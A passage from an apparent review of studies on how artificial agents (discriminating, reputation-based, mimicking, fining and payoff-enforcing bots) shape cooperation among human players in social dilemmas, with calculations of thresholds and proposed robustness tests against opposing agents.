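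The human experiments mostly tested different kinds of agent separately. The nearest thing to a mixture is Harrell and Traeger's random partner, which cooperated about as often as an even mix of constant cooperators and constant defectors would. The figures for those two partners, 70% and 36%, average 53%, close to the 50% assumed for the random one. This somewhat supports the idea that people respond to average behaviour, but no participant faced two opposed agents at once.

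The scripted games in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* could provide a direct test if the partners in a game followed different scripts instead of all five following the same one. Five partners that each contribute 2 per round give 100 units in total, and so do two that each contribute 4, two that contribute nothing and one that contributes 2. The model is shown each player's contributions, so any difference in its behaviour between the two groups would come from the mixture rather than the average. Games in which all five partners contribute the same amount (0, 2 or 4) would supply the single-type comparisons.

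The same test wouldn't work in the public goods game used by Mutzner and colleagues, because people saw only the total. One bot giving 100 tokens and another giving nothing would look the same to them as two bots giving 50 each. A test of Shen and colleagues' result would also need agents that fine cooperators and agents that fine defectors, but none of the bots in these human experiments could fine anyone.

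## What can a designer do who controls only some of the agents?

A designer who adds agents to a market or an online community usually controls only some of the agents there, because other people add their own. Ordinary players respond to the whole mixture. In Shen and colleagues' game, a hostile operator has an easier job than a designer who wants cooperation. For a player choosing between plain cooperation and plain defection at a dilemma strength of 0.2, one antisocial punisher cancels the payoff effect of five prosocial punishers.

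Agents that respond to players' actions are more promising than agents that treat everyone alike, because they can reward cooperation without giving defectors anything to exploit. But researchers have nearly always tested them one kind at a time, so most claims about how they would cope with opposing agents are based on calculation.

### Helping everyone, or only cooperators

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compared "Samaritan" agents, which always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, with "Discriminatory" agents, which cooperate only with cooperators. With 100 ordinary players who copied others almost at random, Samaritans produced much more cooperation, even when there were fewer of them. Discriminatory agents did better when players followed payoffs closely.

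In the equations for a large well-mixed population, a cooperator gives up c to give the other player b. A Discriminatory agent always does what its partner does, so players can't learn a new strategy by copying it, and it influences them only through payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c in every meeting and adds b when the partner is a Discriminatory agent. Cooperation therefore gives the higher payoff once these agents make up more than c/b of the population, however closely players follow payoffs.

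Samaritans always cooperate, so they influence others only by example, and the number needed rises steeply with imitation strength. The table gives the share of the whole population that each kind of agent must exceed for every ordinary player to end up cooperating, when b is 2 and c is 1.

| Imitation strength | Samaritan | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

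The Samaritan figures come from the study's full formula for the threshold. The simplified formula contains an algebra mistake that makes the required share fall as imitation gets stronger, which contradicts the study's simulations.

Discriminatory agents also favor cooperation much more strongly than prosocial punishers do. In Shen and colleagues' game with r at 0.2, a prosocial punisher adds 0.1 to a plain cooperator's payoff advantage over a plain defector. A Discriminatory agent would add 1, because a cooperator gets 1 from it and a defector gets nothing. One Discriminatory agent would offset two antisocial punishers. Even with the equal mixture present at a density of 0.5, slightly more than 0.3 Discriminatory agents per ordinary player would let plain cooperators earn more than plain defectors, provided that no ordinary player punishes.

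All of this assumes that the agent knows what its partner will do. If it guesses correctly with probability q, its contribution falls from 1 to q − (1 − q)(1 + 2r). When r is 0.2, an agent that is right 90% of the time still contributes 0.76, but one that is right less than 58% of the time does harm. In an anonymous game that people play once, an agent would have little basis for guessing.

### Using reputations

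Agents can use reputations to decide whom to help. In *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2024) modelled a population of 100 in which one player at a time decides whether to give up c so that another player gains b. An observer then labels the donor good or bad, and everyone learns the label. "Discriminators" give only to players with good labels. Ordinary players can discriminate, always give or never give, and they can copy the agents.

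The result depends on the social norm, which is the rule for assigning labels. The study compared four:

- Image scoring: giving is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is.
- Simple standing: the only bad act is refusing to give to a good player.
- Stern judging: giving to good players and refusing bad ones are both good, and anything else is bad.
- Shunning: the only good act is giving to a good player.

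With b at twice c, there was little cooperation without agents. When discriminators made up just 4% of the population, cooperation rose considerably under every norm except shunning. Shunning worked too if everyone always regarded the agents as good. With b only 1.1 times c, simple standing and stern judging needed about 15% discriminators. (The paper prints this as 0.15%, which is impossible in a population of 100.)

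Agents that always gave barely changed how often the ordinary players gave. Agents that never gave quickly destroyed cooperation, under every norm and even when b was high. But each run contained only one kind of agent, so discriminators were never tested alongside agents that never gave.

A simple calculation suggests what would happen if they did. Under stern judging, a defector gets a good label by refusing a bad player, so hostile agents can make ordinary defectors look good. Suppose a share e of the population always defects, everybody else discriminates and nobody makes mistakes. A defector has a good label if the last player it refused was bad, so the share of defectors with good labels is

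g = e(1 − g), or g = e/(1 + e).

If half of the population defects, a third of the defectors have good labels at any time. The discriminators' payoff lead over the defectors works out as

[b(1 − e) − c]/(1 + e).

Discriminating therefore yields a higher payoff than defecting only if discriminators make up more than c/b of the population. The threshold is the same as for Discriminatory agents, but ordinary players who discriminate now count towards it, so the designer doesn't have to supply the whole share. If b is twice c and hostile agents make up 20% of the population, more than 62.5% of everyone else would have to discriminate.

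### When people disagree about reputations

The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on who is good. If players keep private ratings, a player who refuses to help a defector looks unfair to anyone who rates that defector as good. That observer may refuse to help that player in turn, and the disagreements multiply. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, found that with private ratings and no artificial agents, cooperation stayed close to zero under every norm except image scoring.

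They then gave ordinary players some chance of meeting a discriminating agent instead of another ordinary player. Players judged the agent only by whether it gave, and they could not copy it. Under image scoring and simple standing, cooperation rose even when only a small share of meetings were with the agent. Under stern judging and shunning, players had to meet it more often, but cooperation then jumped to almost 100%.

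The agent helped by widening the gap between the reputations of cooperators and defectors. It meets many players directly, so it can tell the two apart more easily than players who mostly observe one another. Agreement by itself wasn't the cause, because under shunning, players without the agent mostly agreed that everyone was bad, and adding the agent increased both cooperation and disagreement.

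With the agent discriminating, most ordinary players switched to giving unconditionally, so few would refuse defectors if the agent disappeared. The model also assumes that all artificial agents share one set of ratings. If two companies' agents rated people differently, they could bring back the disagreements that the single agent reduced. As in the earlier model, the study tested agents that always gave and agents that never gave, but each type only on its own. Both mostly failed or did harm.

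### Copying the player

Mimicking agents don't need ratings, because they copy the player they are dealing with. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, tested them in groups of five. Each contributor pays 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor m and then shared equally among the whole group.

Without agents, a contribution costs 1 and returns m/5 to the person who made it, so contributing pays only if m is at least 5. Now suppose agents hold a share s of the other four seats and copy the player. By contributing, the player also causes 4s further contributions, each of which returns another m/5. Contributing pays if

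(m/5)(1 + 4s) ≥ 1, or m ≥ 5/(1 + 4s).

The threshold falls to 2.5 if one of the other four players is an agent and to 1.67 if two are. If all four are agents, it is 1, and the dilemma disappears. In simulations with 1,024 players, cooperation emerged near these thresholds.

The study also tried agents that always contributed. They left the threshold at 5, because a player receives the agents' contributions whether or not the player contributes too. When players could set the agents' behaviour, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money, and the threshold again stayed at 5. Players were no less willing to contribute than without agents, although *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Michigan State University's press release on the study, describes giving players this control as making the situation worse.

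Constant defectors would weaken a group of mimics only by taking places that mimics could have filled. If two of the other four players are agents, the threshold is 1.67 when both are mimics and 2.5 when one of them never contributes. An agent that does the opposite of the player would do more damage, because it would cancel the effect of one mimic. A mimic's mistakes do the same kind of damage, so one that copies correctly 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite counts as 0.8 of a mimic.

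A bigger problem is that real groups contain several people. In the model, every agent copies one central player, and only that player's score counts. An agent can't copy three people who make different choices. If it contributes their average, each person controls only a third of its contribution. In a group of three people and two such agents, a person gains by contributing only if m is at least 3, compared with 1.67 in the model.

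This may help explain why the bot that matched the group's average had no significant effect in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment. With three people and one bot, people would have earned back what they contributed only if the factor was at least 3, and the experiment used 1.5.

### Rewards and fines from outside the game

Some agents affect players' payoffs without playing, as a platform does when it promotes or hides posts. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* places such agents on a lattice where everyone has eight neighbours. Each agent either adds a fixed amount to the payoff of every ordinary player next to it or subtracts a fixed amount, whether or not that player cooperated.

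At a dilemma strength of 0.05, 58% of players cooperated without agents. Agents that subtracted 1 from their neighbours' payoffs kept cooperation high even when they occupied only 10% of the sites, while agents that added 1 reduced cooperation. Only a few clusters of cooperators survive the early part of each run, so the agents' neighbours are mostly defectors. Defectors therefore receive most of the fines or rewards.

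The fines also make everyone poorer, and each agent takes the place of a neighbour who might have cooperated. Without agents, ordinary players earn an average of 8 × 0.58 = 4.64. If fining agents occupy a share s of the sites and every ordinary player cooperates, the average is 8(1 − 2s), which is 6.4 at 10% agents but only 3.2 at 30%. Above about 21%, ordinary players would earn more with no agents, even with a lot of defection.

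This study did mix agents with opposed effects, some rewarding and some fining. In the easy dilemma, mixtures whose effects averaged zero did better than agents that all had no effect. At a dilemma strength of 0.14, where cooperation could not survive without agents, the rewarding agents undermined the others, and cooperation failed when the agents added 0.25 on average. A designer might not think to guard against rewarding agents.

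### How many agents, and how strong?

Fu and colleagues treat the designer's task as a control problem and call their approach "immersive control", because the designer steers the population through agents inside the network instead of giving orders from outside. The designer chooses what share of the network the agents occupy and how much more they give a cooperating neighbour than a defecting one. If players copy only one another and pay little attention to payoffs, these two choices determine the long-run level of cooperation.

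Take a network where everyone has four neighbours and r is 0.4. If Δ is the difference between what an agent gives a cooperator and what it gives a defector, cooperation averages more than 50% in the long run once the agents' share exceeds

0.4/[3(2Δ + 0.8)].

An agent that returns cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection has a Δ of 1, so just under 5% is enough, whereas neutral agents, with a Δ of 0, must make up 17%. The study's formula predicts that cooperation peaks at about 78% with reciprocating agents, compared with 56% with neutral ones. The higher peak comes when reciprocating agents occupy about 41% of the network, and adding more reduces cooperation.

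An agent that always cooperates gives a cooperator 1 and a defector 1.4, so its Δ is −0.4. An agent that always defects also has a Δ of −0.4, because a cooperator loses 0.4 to it and a defector loses nothing. The bracket in the formula is then zero, so no number of agents is enough.

The formula should also apply to a random mixture if Δ is the average over all the agents. A mixture of half reciprocating agents and half constant defectors has an average Δ of 0.3, which raises the required share from 5% to about 10%. If the other half are antisocial punishers with a fine of 0.3, the required share rises to 12%. So reciprocating agents could still be effective among many opposing agents in this model. But players who copied the agents could also copy the hostile ones, which would make the designer's task harder. The designer also loses direct control of the total share and the average Δ, since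 every agent that somebody else adds changes both.

### Control over one rival, but not two

A zero-determinant strategy lets one player in a repeated game enforce a fixed relation between the players' payoffs, whatever the others do. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose, 2025) studies such strategies among firms that choose how much to produce, where the price falls as total output rises. Together, the firms earn the most if they all limit production, so "cooperation" here means collusion, which benefits the firms but harms their customers.

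The controlling firm used a strategy that guarantees it the same average profit as its rivals. This worked against one rival that gradually adjusted its behaviour to earn more. The rival could raise its own profit only by raising the controlling firm's profit equally, so it learned to hold back, and both firms earned about 0.054 per round.

With two such rivals, the strategy still kept the controlling firm's profit equal to the rivals' average, but the rivals no longer colluded. They earned about 0.040 each, although they could have earned 0.050 each if both had held back production. The strategy ties the controlling firm's profit only to the rivals' average, so one rival can still gain at the other's expense. In a typical round, if both rivals hold back, each earns 0.056, but either can earn 0.063 by producing more. If one rival is already producing more, the other gains nothing by holding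 back.

The two rivals were ordinary profit-seekers, not hostile agents, yet together they were enough to end the control that had worked on one. The study suggests the reverse arrangement, in which several firms coordinate their strategies to control a single rival. It proves that such an alliance can enforce equal average profits, but it doesn't simulate whether the rival would then collude. A designer who controls most of the agents might be able to use this approach, but one who controls only a few could not.

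### Who benefits when only some people adopt?

Even when a designer's agents succeed, their users may not gain the most. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies consumers who want to run appliances when electricity is cheap. If they all choose the same hours, demand rises and so does the price.

In the simplest version, two people prefer the same time slot. If both use it, each pays 1. If one moves, the person who stays pays 0 and the one who moves pays 1 + p, where p is the added inconvenience. If both move, each pays 2 + p. Taking turns would lower their total cost, but players who care little about the future tend to stick to their preferred slot. The study's agents receive an extra reward during training when they give up their preferred slot and costs fall for everyone. They need to see only prices and total demand.

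When one side adopted such an agent and the other didn't, both paid less than without agents. But the adopter was more likely to move first, so the non-adopter more often got the cheap slot first. Under the study's payoffs, if the players take turns, the one who moves first pays an average of (1 + p)/(1 + δ) and the other pays δ times that amount, where δ is the weight players give to the next round relative to the current one.

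| δ (with p = 0.5) | Person who moves first | Person who moves second |
|---|---|---|
| No turn-taking | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

When players are patient, adopters and non-adopters gain nearly the same amount. When they are impatient, the adopter saves less than 1% and the non-adopter saves almost half. Perera and colleagues conclude that adopters are not at a structural disadvantage. But under their payoffs, a person who moves first pays more than 1 whenever δ is below p, so the conclusion can't hold for very impatient players.

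It would be rational for people to wait for others to adopt the designer's agents, so a designer who needs a minimum share of agents might never reach that share, even though every additional user would help the group.

### Testing agents in the mixtures they will meet

The table compares what the different agents need to know and what can go wrong.

| Agent | What it needs to know | Main weakness | Tested with opposing agents? |
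|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | what its partner will do | mistakes about partners | no |
| Reputation-based | a rating of each partner | conflicting ratings | no |
| Mimicking | one player's choice | groups with several people | no |
| Third-party | nothing about the players | lower payoffs | yes, rewarding with fining agents |
| Payoff-enforcing | everyone's last move | two or more adaptive rivals | no |
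| Energy-scheduling | prices and total demand | non-adopters may gain more | no, only with non-adopters |

A test without opposing agents can be badly misleading. The next table shows the share of ordinary players who end up cooperating when agents that always defect are added to a population with Discriminatory agents. Ordinary players can only cooperate or defect, and they can copy the defecting agents. The figures are calculated for a large well-mixed population using the Fermi rule, with r at 0.2 and κ at 0.1.

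| Discriminatory agents per ordinary player | No defecting agents | 0.2 defecting agents per player | 0.5 defecting agents per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Differences in robustness appear only when somebody else's agents are present, so all four designs look equally good in the first column. A designer who looked only at that column and wanted to save money would choose the smallest design, which fails completely when one defecting agent joins for every five players.

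A useful test would therefore keep the designer's agents fixed and vary what others add. It should include constant defectors and antisocial punishers, but also unconditional cooperators and generous third-party agents, which can reduce cooperation even though they aren't designed to. It should also include another operator's version of the same agent, since two sets of reputation-based agents might classify different players as trustworthy. The test should vary the game too, because defecting agents that ruin cooperation in one game can raise it in a snowdrift game.

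The designer should also test each mixture in both a cooperative population and one that mostly defects, because some agents can protect existing cooperation but can't create it. The tests should measure ordinary players' payoffs as well as their cooperation rate, since agents that fine others could raise cooperation while leaving everybody worse off.

Designers can't test every mixture, so it is more practical to increase the number of opposing agents until cooperation breaks down, then compare that number with how many are likely to appear. For a design with 0.3 Discriminatory agents per ordinary player, the equations behind the table give a breaking point of about 0.29 defecting agents per player.
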